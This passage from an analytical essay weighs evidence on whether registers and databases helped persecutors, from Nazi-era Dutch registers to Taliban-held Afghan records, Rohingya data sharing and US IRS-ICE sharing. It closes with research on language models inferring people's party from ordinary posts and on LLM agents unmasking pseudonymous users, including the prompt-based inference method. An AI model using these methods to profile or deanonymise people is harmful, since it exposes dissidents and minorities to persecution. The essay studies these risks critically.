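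Denmark is the best case that the absence of a list saves lives, but warnings seem to have mattered at least as much. When the Germans prepared to deport the Danish Jews in 1943, they had no register, so they raided the offices of the Jewish community to get names. They found little, because the community's board had moved its papers into public archives nine days earlier. About 7,200 of some 8,000 Jews reached Sweden by boat. But the plan had also leaked, almost the whole community lived in Copenhagen and could hear the warning, and neutral Sweden was close by. In Rome that October, the SS officer Theodor Dannecker had a stolen membership list, a second list from the interior ministry and a map of the city, yet many Jews escaped because rumours of the operation had been going round for days.

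The effort persecutors put into getting lists is evidence that lists were useful to them. Where they had none, they used cruder methods. In the part of France that Italy had occupied, for example, the SS seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised.

### Dutch towns with the same register

Comparing Dutch municipalities is a cleaner test, because the occupiers, the law and the forms were the same in all of them. Croes and Tammes matched the lists of Jews that municipalities had drawn up in 1941 and 1942 against a memorial book of the dead, which let them estimate survival in 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish residents. After the war the Dutch government had the registration forms destroyed, but many towns had kept copies of their lists.

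Estimated survival rates varied widely between municipalities. In Enschede, which had 1,264 Jewish residents, 52% survived. The rate was 23% in the city of Groningen and 12% in Winschoten, a smaller town in the same province. But Tammes read the letters between the mayors and Lentz's office and found no municipality that had sabotaged the registration. Zeeland officials began listing Jews in June 1940, before anyone ordered it, yet Zeeland had the highest survival rate of any province, at 56%. That figure is based on only 174 people.

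Croes concludes that nearly complete registration cannot be the reason so few Dutch Jews survived. This is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. A register that was the same everywhere would not explain why death rates differed between towns, but it could still have raised the death rate in all of them. The differences do show that being on the register did not by itself determine whether someone survived. Elsewhere in the article, Croes writes more carefully that registration "could at best make the persecution easier to execute".

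Among the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents, survival was lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German. It was higher where more Jews had converted to Christianity, probably because converts linked other Jews to people who could hide them. It was also higher where more Catholics lived, which Croes had not expected. Having a pro-German mayor made no significant difference, which would be surprising if the zeal of town hall officials had been decisive.

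Croes suspects that the hunt for people in hiding mattered most. From April 1943 until the liberation, the German security police in Maastricht recorded 52 arrests of Jews for hiding or other offences, while their colleagues in Amsterdam recorded 5,094. Allowing for the size of the two Jewish populations, the Amsterdam office was about ten times as successful. In Limburg, the province the Maastricht office covered, about 10% of Jews in hiding were caught, roughly a third of the Amsterdam rate, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014). The Amsterdam hunters included a band of 54 Dutch Nazis who worked for bounties. Nationally, Croes counts at least 12,000 people caught in hiding. Griffioen and Zeller think this figure is too high, because some of those arrests were for offences such as breaking the curfew. People in hiding had left their registered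 addresses, so the hunters needed informers more than files.

Even people on the same list had very different chances of survival. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes 2017) followed about 77,000 Jews on an Amsterdam registration list, about a quarter of whom survived. Its model gives a young, Dutch-born woman without a job, who belonged to the main Jewish congregation, a 24% chance of surviving. The estimate is 66% for an otherwise similar woman who had converted, 63% for one married to a non-Jew, and 13% for one who was an unskilled worker. German policy explains part of the difference, since most intermarried Jews could claim exemption from deportation. Money and non-Jewish friends probably account for much of the rest.

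Tammes's data also weaken one argument for the importance of registers. Seltzer and Anderson report that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and say the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. But the foreign-born Jews in Tammes's study were all on the list, and they still had a 34% chance of surviving, compared with 24% for those born in the Netherlands. Many had seen Nazi rule before and may have been quicker to hide.

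There is still evidence that the Dutch register led to deaths. From September 1942 about half the Jews in Amsterdam who received a summons did not report. The city's police, under a collaborating chief, then took thousands of people from their homes in the evenings, for which they needed addresses. Marriage records also did harm. In 1941, 18,886 people whom the Germans classed as full Jews had declared a non-Jewish husband or wife. Lentz's office thought the number was too high, and the Germans made such couples register again. By the end of November 1942 only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes thinks that without the first count the discrepancy might never have been noticed, and that thousands more people might have qualified for exemption. Despite his verdict on the 21 territories, he attributes part of the high Dutch death toll to registration.

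### Punch cards and paper

*The Nazi Census* (Aly and Roth 2017) makes the strongest case that registries mattered. The book first appeared in German in 1984 and began almost as a polemic against plans for registration in West Germany. It treats registration in every form, from pencil lists to punch-card machines, as the first step in the war against the Jews. Aly and Roth also hold that the 1939 census was the cornerstone of Jewish registration in Austria. The historians Exner and Schimany doubt that officials used the census for the transport lists of early 1941, because clerks had not yet copied the addresses onto cards and many addresses were out of date. They accept that the totals helped in planning.

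The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's view that the Germans found their victims without modern technology is mostly compatible with Aly and Roth's claim, because their claim includes paper records. The remaining dispute is whether lists of any kind had to come before the killing, and the killings in the east show that they did not.

Frohman's account explains why the machines mattered so little. Officials stored and sent their data on paper, and this limited how far they could use the data to control people. Until the spring of 1941 local officials could not compare the ancestry cards from the 1939 census with their population registers. The regime had also set up a National Registry, a card file arranged by age group, and it stopped work on this in 1943 after Martin Bormann, the head of the Nazi Party's chancellery, calculated that doing so would free about three thousand staff. (Himmler told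 local officials to keep a simpler file of the same age groups.)

Processing the registrations was slow in the Netherlands too. Lentz rented a punch-card machine to process and count the declarations, but copying the forms into a card file still took 25 typists from the Jewish Council several months. The German security police grew impatient and asked the municipalities for their own lists. Clerks fixed a small metal clip to the card of each person classed as a full Jew so that they could pick those cards out by hand. But eighteen months passed between the order to register and the first deportation trains, which was enough time to do the work on paper.

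### Neighbours and cards in Rwanda

The evidence on what the records added is thinner for Rwanda, and Seltzer and Anderson do not show how many victims the register helped the organisers find. Most Rwandans lived in the countryside, where neighbours often knew which families were Tutsi, so killers in their own commune may have needed identity cards as little as the killers in Kavala did. Strangers at a roadblock could use the card to decide whether someone lived. If so, removing ethnicity from the cards before 1994 would mainly have helped people who were away from home or fleeing, and there may have been a great many such people. Estimating how many would require knowing how many people died at roadblocks and how many near their homes.

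### What the argument still needs

The claim that today's data would serve future persecutors as the registries served earlier ones needs different evidence. It would have to show that the data reveal who belongs to the group, or allow someone to infer it without a register, and that a persecutor could get hold of them. It would also have to rule out easier sources, such as neighbours or a party newspaper. The best evidence would come from places where the same police pursued the same group with good data in one district and poor data in another. The Dutch towns come close, but they differed in their police, not in the quality of their data.

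The historical evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual one. Records make persecution easier and more complete, especially where the police are willing to take part and people still live at their registered addresses. Nobody has managed to measure how much more complete. Records do not start a persecution, however. The Dutch had kept population registers for ninety years before the Germans came, and in Riga the killing began before anyone had drawn up a register of the city's Jews.

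## Modern databases that passed to new owners or new purposes

Databases built in the past twenty-five years have become dangerous through capture, sharing and merging. Capture happens when a new regime takes control of a country and inherits its records, as Germany did when it occupied the Netherlands and gained the Dutch population register. Sharing happens when whoever holds the records passes them to another state. Merging happens when a government joins files that its own agencies collected for separate purposes, or puts one of them to a new use, as when the US Census Bureau used data it had collected to help remove Japanese Americans.

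Who can prevent the harm depends on how a database passes to a new owner or purpose. Technicians can wipe a database before a hostile army arrives, an aid agency can refuse to collect data that a foreign government might want, and courts can restrain their own country's government.

### Capture: Afghanistan

The United States and its allies spent two decades and hundreds of millions of dollars building databases for Afghanistan (Bajak, 2021, *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban*). The army and police payroll system was created to stop fraud. Another system compared recruits' fingerprints with prisoners' to keep Taliban infiltrators out of the security forces. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Seven months later, Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* described six systems and what was known about who held them.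 The table adds Bajak's figures.

| System | What it held | Who had it after the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| National identity register (e-Tazkira) | Religion, ethnicity, tribal links, profession, father's and grandfather's names, fingerprints, iris scan, photograph | Apparently the Taliban |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' current addresses, families, cars and number plates, biometrics | The Taliban, according to judges; unconfirmed |
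| Intelligence agency payroll | Personal and biometric data on staff | The Taliban, according to a former official; unconfirmed |
| Army and police payroll | More than 40 fields on over 700,000 people | Disputed |
| Afghan biometric database | 8.5 million records on recruits, government foes and civilians | Nobody: a Pentagon engineer said it had been erased |
| US military biometric database | Fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | The United States, but the Taliban seized some handheld scanners |

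The army and police payroll would have been the most useful database to someone hunting soldiers. It held each recruit's home address, his relatives' personal details, and the names, addresses and jobs of two people who had vouched for him, so it could also be used to find his family and friends. One former official told a journalist that the Taliban could use the system. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the US government had removed the servers. The adviser's account is second-hand, but it came from people who had worked with the system, so it is probably the more reliable of the two.

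Some Afghans had already hidden their occupations to protect themselves. A former deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five judges left out their profession because they feared the Taliban would one day read the records. Politicians and officials had argued for most of a decade over whether the identity register should include ethnicity and religion, and it eventually included both.

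The best evidence that the Taliban used biometrics comes from a former military commander whom they detained for 12 days in November 2021. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with an American handheld device, and told him they would kill him if it confirmed that he had been in the military. The device found no match. A complete database of army personnel should have included him, so his case shows that the Taliban were attempting biometric searches but suggests that his captors lacked the army's data. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* similarly distinguishes attempted searches from access to data.

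Other accounts are weaker. A judge said that Taliban fighters looking for her had gone to her mother's house, whose address was recorded only in the Supreme Court's payroll, but a neighbour or relative could also have told them. Members of a Telegram group for judges gave a hearsay report that the Taliban had identified a colleague by his fingerprints when he tried to renew his passport. A Taliban brigade commander told a news outlet that his unit was searching national databases for journalists and "so-called human rights people", but he had an obvious interest in frightening them. Journalists had reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters stopped buses, scanned the passengers and killed those they identified as members of the security forces. Nobody knows where the fighters got the data, according to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*.

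The killings are much better documented than the use of databases. Human Rights Watch found that the Taliban had killed or forcibly disappeared 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks. Lighthouse Reports' *Hunted by the Taliban* (2025) lists at least 110 killings of former soldiers and police since 2023, each confirmed by two independent sources. The UN documented another 14 between July and September 2025, according to KabulNow's *UN Says Taliban Continue Arbitrary Arrests and Killings of Former Officials* (2025).

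The Taliban could find these people without a database. Three former special forces soldiers told Lighthouse Reports that the Taliban had tortured them for colleagues' contact details. Interrogators asked one of them about a particular colleague, and by the time they let him go, that colleague was dead. At checkpoints, Taliban fighters compared travellers with lists of names and photographs of former soldiers and police. The lists may have come from seized records, but they could also have been compiled from the contacts and photographs on a phone.

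A list can also reach an enemy by accident. In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence leaked the names of more than 18,000 Afghans who had worked for British forces, along with those of some of their relatives. *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), summarises the evidence. The charity Refugee Legal Support surveyed 350 Afghans affected by the leak, and 21 said that relatives had been killed because of it. In July 2025 the British defence secretary had no information that anyone had died as a result. The 21 knew that their relatives were dead, but most could hardly have known how the killers had found them.

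It is also partly uncertain whether the Taliban singled out these victims for their affiliation. The Taliban attribute the killings to personal enmity or ordinary policing. The agency's *Motives and victim profiles* describes a culture of revenge in which feuds, tribal loyalties and extortion are hard to separate from politics. In Khost province, tribal leaders negotiated a settlement that spared a whole militia. Army service is a job, but when the Taliban killed people because they saw it as proof of loyalty to the defeated side, the killings fit the definition of targeting by affiliation. A released prisoner who hunts the judge who sentenced him is taking personal revenge, even if he finds the judge in the same payroll file the Taliban used.

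### Sharing: the Rohingya refugees

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in Myanmar, where the law effectively denies them citizenship. In 2017 an army campaign drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. The next year the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering the refugees, recording their families, places of origin, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Each refugee over 12 received a "Smart Card", which people in the camps needed for food and health care.

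Between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data on each person, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. UNHCR acknowledged to Human Rights Watch that from 2019 the data on these lists came from the joint registration, in non-digital forms such as images of thumbprints, but said it had no part in drawing up the lists, according to *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021).

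They disagree about consent. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said staff had told them they were registering to get aid, without mentioning Myanmar. The other said staff did ask him about sharing his data, and he agreed because he thought he would lose the card if he refused. Another refugee, one of only three interviewees who could read English, later noticed that his English-only receipt had the box for sharing data with Myanmar ticked "yes", though he said nobody had asked him.

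In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), UNHCR replied that staff had asked families separately, in their own languages, whether their data could be shared with Myanmar, and had confirmed each family's consent at least twice. It said families who refused received the same aid as everyone else. It defended the data collection as a way to protect the refugees' right to return, since most had no papers to prove where they came from.

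The interviews cannot show how often the process failed, because the sample was far from typical. Of the 24 interviewees, 21 were among the roughly 42,000 people Myanmar had accepted at the time, who made up about 5% of those on the lists. The interviews do show that some people did not understand what would happen to their data, and UNHCR conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. The best evidence would be the number of families who refused, but UNHCR did not give Human Rights Watch that number. Even a perfect consent form would have had a weakness, because the people asking for consent also controlled the refugees' food.

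Under its global guidelines, UNHCR should not share information on individual cases with the authorities of a refugee's country of origin, but the data reached those authorities through Bangladesh. The agency also signed its agreement with Bangladesh without first carrying out a full data protection assessment, although Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and 1990s.

By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone on the lists to return, and UNHCR's monitoring had found no harm from the sharing. The 21 refugees nonetheless fled their huts and hid in other camps after learning that Myanmar had accepted them. One already knew he was on a Myanmar government list of suspected insurgents and feared the offer of return was a trap.

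Later figures make that fear look more reasonable. *Over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Myanmar said in August 2026 it had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 people on Bangladesh's list. It accepted 308,797 as former residents and could not verify 113,507. Bangladesh compiled the list to send refugees home, but Myanmar also used it to class 4,241 people as having taken part in "terrorist activities". Those people are probably safe from Myanmar's police while they stay in Bangladesh, but the registration also recorded their families and home villages, and some of them may still have relatives in Rakhine.

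The list in effect singles people out by ethnicity, since nearly everyone on it is Rohingya. Bangladesh's aim was to repatriate them. The persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar is well established, but it began long before the list existed. Most of the harms Human Rights Watch attributes to the data are things Myanmar might do with it.

In 2026 seven Bangladeshi government bodies, including the foreign ministry, the telecoms regulator and the Election Commission, were due to gain access to the refugees' data through a new database. The Election Commission wants access so it can keep Rohingya off the voter rolls. Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data on to Myanmar, according to UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*. In 2018 refugees could, at least on paper, refuse to let Bangladesh share their data with Myanmar and still receive aid. Under the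 new arrangement, however, anyone who refuses all processing of their data may lose their registration, and with it their protection and assistance.

### Merging: federal records in the United States

Immigrants without legal status often pay US taxes, using numbers that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to people who have no Social Security number, so the IRS has their addresses. In April 2025 it agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Tax returns are confidential, but the government relied on a federal statute that lets the IRS disclose some information to officials investigating crimes unrelated to tax.

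ICE asked for 1.28 million records that summer, and the IRS gave it more than 47,000. In November 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the agreement and barred the IRS from disclosing more without first telling the court, according to TaxProf Blog's *ICE and the IRS* (2025). In February 2026, she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times. By then the IRS had admitted that it mistakenly gave ICE data on thousands of immigrants, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

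Two days earlier, in a separate lawsuit by an immigrant rights group, a federal appeals court had refused to block the agreement, reasoning that an address alone is not protected "taxpayer return information", according to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. Later in 2026 the same appeals court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the IRS's procedure "failed to ensure that ICE's requests complied with statutory requirements", as quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. The two appeal rulings are compatible because the IRS may be allowed to give ICE addresses but still has to check that each request meets the conditions in the statute.

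Courts responded far faster than anyone did to the US census's wartime disclosure of names, which took 64 years to come to light. But ICE had the records before the court could stop the sharing, and blocking further disclosures does not undo that. The people concerned were suspected of being in the country illegally, which is a legal status and not a belief, religion or ethnicity. Nothing in these rulings shows that the IRS or ICE chose anyone by affiliation. The sharing would become targeting by affiliation if officials used nationality or ethnicity to decide whose records to request.

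The tax agreement was part of a wider effort. 404 Media's *ICE Plans Central Database of Health, Labor, Housing Agency Data* describes plans in April 2025 to combine several agencies' records for immigration enforcement. Palantir, a data analysis company, was building a new system for ICE called ImmigrationOS. WIRED had reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, was working on a master database that included voting records. Voting records deserve special care because voters in many US states register with a party, so the records may state a person's political affiliation. A government does not need to know a voter's party to check their citizenship, but it could receive that information with the rest of the file. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts such sharing between federal agencies.

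In July 2026, 404 Media published a leaked ICE inventory of 115 tools in 11 categories. The inventory dates from May 2024, so ICE had these tools before Trump returned to office. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* explains how investigators could use them together. Accurint is a commercial service for finding people, addresses and phone numbers. Locate X lets an investigator draw a boundary around a place and see which phones were there. Other tools collect social media posts and map the connections between accounts. One travel database held more than a billion records of airline journeys.

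Some of the data came from people who had no reason to think of immigration enforcement when they provided it. The inventory includes a database of insurance claims and, according to Cushing (2026), in *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools*, the complaints that consumers send to the Federal Trade Commission. Joining these files still takes some work, since the inventory describes many separate systems with their own access rules, not a single database. The inventory predates newer tools, such as the facial recognition app that officers use to identify people on the street.

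The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, responded that the agency uses technology to investigate crime and support law enforcement, as other police forces do. The inventory does not contradict this. It does not record how often officers used each tool, whom they searched for, or whether they needed a warrant. It shows that ICE could trace a person from a phone number to an address, a car and acquaintances, but gives no evidence that anyone did so because of the person's politics.

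### The 2025 directive on political violence

Critics fear that the government will use these tools against its political opponents. They point to NSPM-7, a memorandum Trump signed on 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025) gives the government's reason as a dramatic rise in assassinations and other political violence. The government regards the attacks as part of organised campaigns to silence people with opposing views, so it wants investigators to pursue the networks behind them.

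The FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces are instructed to "investigate, prosecute, and disrupt" people and organisations engaged in political violence and intimidation. Taken alone, this instruction starts from conduct, as an ordinary police inquiry does.

In the opening section, which gives its account of the problem, the government lists the beliefs as "common threads" that it says drive the violence: anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, support for overthrowing the government, extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility towards people with traditional American views on family, religion and morality. Only support for overthrowing the government comes close to describing violence. The others are opinions or attitudes, and the passage does not define them. They are also mostly associated with one side of politics. For example, the list includes hostility towards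 people with traditional views but not hostility towards people who reject those views.

The memorandum also refers to "motivations and indicia" that unite the violence under the banner of anti-fascism. Indicia are signs by which something can be recognised. While a motive helps to explain why a known attacker acted, a sign can help to find an attacker nobody has identified yet. If that sign is a belief, the search starts with everyone who holds it. Very few of those people will be planning violence, so nearly all the suspects would be innocent.

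Lawyers disagree more about the directive's effects than its wording. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Federal Strategy Targets Domestic Terrorism* (2025), tells nonprofits and their donors to expect scrutiny if they work on politically sensitive subjects such as race, immigration or gender. Epstein (2026) goes further in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, arguing that databases built by Palantir and the surveillance company Babel Street give the government the means to identify, track and act against the directive's targets.

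Epstein argues about what the tools make possible and does not describe an investigation under the directive in which agents used them that way. Epstein's more direct allegation is that the State Department already uses similar technology to decide whose visas to revoke, and has extended social media checks to visa applicants, which in effect screens them for their political views. If so, officials are singling people out for their beliefs, and the harm is a lost or refused visa.

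## Inferring political affiliation from text, behaviour and faces

Police often don't need to infer people's opinions, because people publish them. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, an intelligence-sharing office inside the Philadelphia Police Department, warned police agencies across the United States that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. Its staff had searched social media for posts opposing the centres, as Sledge and Biddle (2026) report in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. One anonymous user had said they wanted to "burn down" data centres, which the police could reasonably look into. The other examples included a Facebook meme and references to a fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*.

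The center acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area, but it listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful protest, so the center was treating lawful opposition as a possible sign of extremism, much as Trump's 2025 memorandum on political violence does with its "indicia". Pennsylvania had a similar case in 2010, when its governor apologised because the state's homeland security office had hired a private firm to report on groups that included anti-fracking activists.

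The alert, like the police file on John Catt, amounts to targeting by affiliation if surveillance itself counts as harm. It didn't require AI, since an officer could have found posts like these with an ordinary search. AI makes more difference when people keep their politics private or write about them under a pseudonym.

### How a model infers a trait

People's politics tend to correlate with their nonpolitical habits. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of driving a pickup truck or an electric car and of choosing brewed tea or a latte. Such patterns can arise because people choose friends and neighbours who resemble them and then pick up each other's tastes.

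A single habit reveals little, but habits add up. Suppose that two parties are the same size, and that 60% of one party's supporters use a certain slang word, against 20% of the other's. Someone who uses the word is three times as likely to support the first party, which makes the chance 75%. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength raises the odds to nine to one, or 90%. Real signs overlap, so the second one usually adds less than that. But most people who use the internet leave hundreds of them, including browsing histories and the times at which they post. Personality researchers call these traces "behavioural residue", according to the systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*

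Until recently, a researcher had to teach a program how much weight to give each sign, using people whose traits were already known. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel did this with Facebook Likes. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* outlines their method, which began with a table of users and 55,000 Likes, where a 1 meant that the user had liked that item. They shrank the 55,000 columns to 100 with singular value decomposition, which combines columns that tend to go together into a smaller number of scores. Then they predicted users' characteristics from the 100 scores. Facebook had patented a way to extract psychological traits from Likes in 2012. Kosinski told PsyPost, in *Facial recognition technology can predict a person's political orientation with 72% accuracy*, that he had tested the company's approach and found that it could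 expose traits from sexual orientation to personality.

This older method still works on ordinary writing. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on Reddit comments can detect sensitive attributes, with gender and age easier to predict than personality. But the method needs new labelled examples for each trait. A police force looking for sympathisers of a banned party would first have to identify many of them and collect their data.

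Large language models remove the need for labelled examples of Republicans and Democrats. Developers train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where people of every political persuasion write about cars, music and God. In the process, the models learn how those subjects are associated with politics.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the attack formally. An attacker wants to infer attributes *a*₁ to *a*ₖ of a person from text *t* that the person has written. The attacker places instructions before and after the text to form a prompt, P(*t*), and gives it to a ready-made model, M. The model's answer, M(P(*t*)), pairs each attribute with an estimated value. The attacker does not change the model's parameters and improves the results only by rewording the prompt. Switching from age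 to religion therefore requires changing only a few words, whereas the older method would have needed a new dataset.

### Parties inferred from ordinary conversation

Lee and colleagues tested how well this works for party politics. Their first source was Debate.org, a debating website where 1,776 users had declared themselves Republicans and 1,735 had declared themselves Democrats. Their second was Reddit, which has no field for a user's party. They labelled 1,000 people Republicans because their comments had received positive scores on average in the r/Conservative forum, and 1,000 people Democrats by the same test in r/democrats. After cleaning the data, they had 1,992 Reddit users. To check the labels, five of the researchers sorted 50 comments by party. They agreed with the labels 85% of the time on average, and 92% of the time when they decided by majority vote.

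The researchers discarded comments from the two subreddits they had used for the labels. They combined each user's remaining comments within each subreddit into one text, and did the same with each debater's arguments in a debate. They then asked two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, whether each text's author leaned Republican or Democratic, and to rate confidence in the answer from 1 to 5.

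They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the imaginary town described earlier, the police program had a precision of 30% and a recall of 75%, so its F1 for party members would be 0.43. Lee and colleagues calculated F1 for Republicans and for Democrats and averaged the two scores, which they call macro F1. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Because their two groups were nearly equal in size, a score of 0.8 means the model was right about roughly four people in five, provided it mistook about as many Republicans for Democrats as Democrats for Republicans.

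Inferring political affiliation from a single text was hard. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.619 and 0.534. But reported confidence helped show which inferences were reliable. GPT-4o did no better than chance when it gave its lowest confidence rating and scored above 0.8 when it gave its highest.

Lee and colleagues used these ratings to combine the labels on each person's texts. If GPT-4o labels seven of a user's texts Republican, each with a confidence of 2, and three Democratic, each with a confidence of 5, a simple majority vote classifies the user as a Republican. Weighting each vote by its confidence classifies the user as a Democrat, by 15 to 14. The third method takes a majority vote among only the texts with the highest confidence, so it also classifies the user as a Democrat. This last method did best in 10 of the 12 combinations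 of model, website and type of text, but on the non-political Debate.org texts it used only about 30% of what people had written.

The most striking result comes from Lee and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to infer Reddit users' parties from non-political subreddits alone. Their results differed considerably across several tests.

| GPT-4o on non-political Reddit text | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One text at a time | 0.606 |
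| Each user's most confident texts combined | 0.799 |
| The same, averaged over five separate fifths of the data | 0.689 |
| The same, after a filter removed texts that resembled political writing | 0.722 |

The 0.799 figure comes from the main analysis. The score probably dropped to 0.689 because there was less text per person. If the researchers divided the texts rather than the users into fifths, each test had only about a fifth of each person's writing, and so fewer revealing texts to choose from. That would also help explain why combining texts improved the scores more on Reddit, where users had about 23 texts each, than on Debate.org, where they had about six. Someone who posts a lot is easier to classify, even if no single post reveals much.

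The "non-political" label was also applied loosely. GPT-4o sorted the subreddits into 23 topics from their descriptions, and the non-political topics included r/MarchAgainstNazis (under society), r/Anarcho_Capitalism (philosophy) and r/climateskeptics (science). Posting in any of these is close to declaring a political opinion. The filter was meant to deal with this, but its classifier was only moderately good at telling political texts from others. The best estimate for truly non-political conversation is therefore probably nearer 0.7 than 0.8.

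GPT-4o's scores on Debate.org varied widely by topic, from 0.750 on politics, 0.742 on religion, 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health to lower scores on sports, music, fashion and films. A topic tended to be more revealing if people discussed it in language close to that of politics, or if the same users also took part in political debates. Within a topic, certain words were associated with high confidence, including "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Republicans and Democrats used some of the most informative words, such as "abortion", about equally often, so the model must have drawn on how people used them.

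Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on 80% of the data and compared them with the language models, which were given no labelled examples. On single non-political texts from Debate.org, the best conventional classifier scored 0.612 and GPT-4o scored 0.619, which was not a significant difference. For whole Reddit users, again judged from non-political text, the conventional classifier scored 0.619 and GPT-4o scored 0.642 when both used a majority vote, and GPT-4o reached about 0.69 when the researchers used its confidence ratings. The gain in accuracy was modest, and the bigger change is that an investigator no longer needs training data or the expertise to use it.

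An investigator may not need a company's permission either. Meta has published the parameters of its open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, so anyone can run it on their own computer. After the filter removed political texts, the model scored 0.745 on Reddit users, slightly above GPT-4o.

### Untested cases outside the two parties

Every person in these tests was a Republican or a Democrat, and the model had to name one party or the other. The task was easier in three ways than searching the general public. About half of the subjects belonged to whichever party the model was looking for, whereas a persecuted group is often a small minority, which lowers precision. The tests included nobody who was indifferent to politics, so they can't show how often a model would assign a party to someone who has none. The subjects were also unusually open about their politics, since they had either declared a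 party or won approval in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this last point and add that their data cover only English text and American politics.

These gaps matter more where people have most reason to worry. Members of a banned party have good reason to avoid its vocabulary, and a small party whose members use a less widely spoken language will appear less in a model's training data. But a police force that already has some informers and seized phones could give a model examples, which Lee and colleagues did not do for GPT-4o.

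In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) studied users of X (formerly Twitter), a group closer to a whole electorate. Cerina gave GPT-4o their posts, profile details and pictures and asked it to estimate each person's characteristics and voting choices in the 2024 US presidential election. The prompts also described how the user's state had voted in 2020. After Cerina statistically adjusted the results to match the population, the final poll of 1,054 users gave the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.).

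This result is impressive as polling, but it is weaker evidence that the model classified individuals correctly. A poll can predict the overall result in Texas while misclassifying many Texans, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The prompt also included past results, which gave the model part of the answer. A correct forecast of a contest between two main candidates also doesn't show how well the method would identify members of a small party.

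Newer AI systems can also place a person on a political scale. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with AI assistants from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scripted users, identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, revealed their views in small talk, discussed a topic such as abortion or climate change, and then asked the assistant to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistants inferred the users' overall ideology from the opinions they had voiced. xAI's Grok also adapted later answers to the user's presumed views on gun control, which the user had not mentioned.

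Timoneda's test was easier than Lee and colleagues', because the users voiced political opinions, and a scripted conservative may be more typical than a real one. But it shows that everyday AI assistants can now infer their users' politics. People tell these assistants a great deal about themselves, so someone could also infer their politics from their conversation histories. Lee and colleagues' scores, from models released in 2024, probably understate what current models can do.

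### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Many dissidents state their politics openly under a pseudonym. An investigator can read their affiliation in their posts and needs only their name. Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real identity.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, used GPT-4 to profile pseudonymous Reddit users and found that fewer than 5% disclosed an explicit identifier, though many revealed background details and locations. Users who shared sensitive information also tended to share fewer details that could identify them, but this protects them only if nobody combines the remaining details.

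Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a language model could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, account handles and web links. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and act on what it finds, and asked it who the person was.

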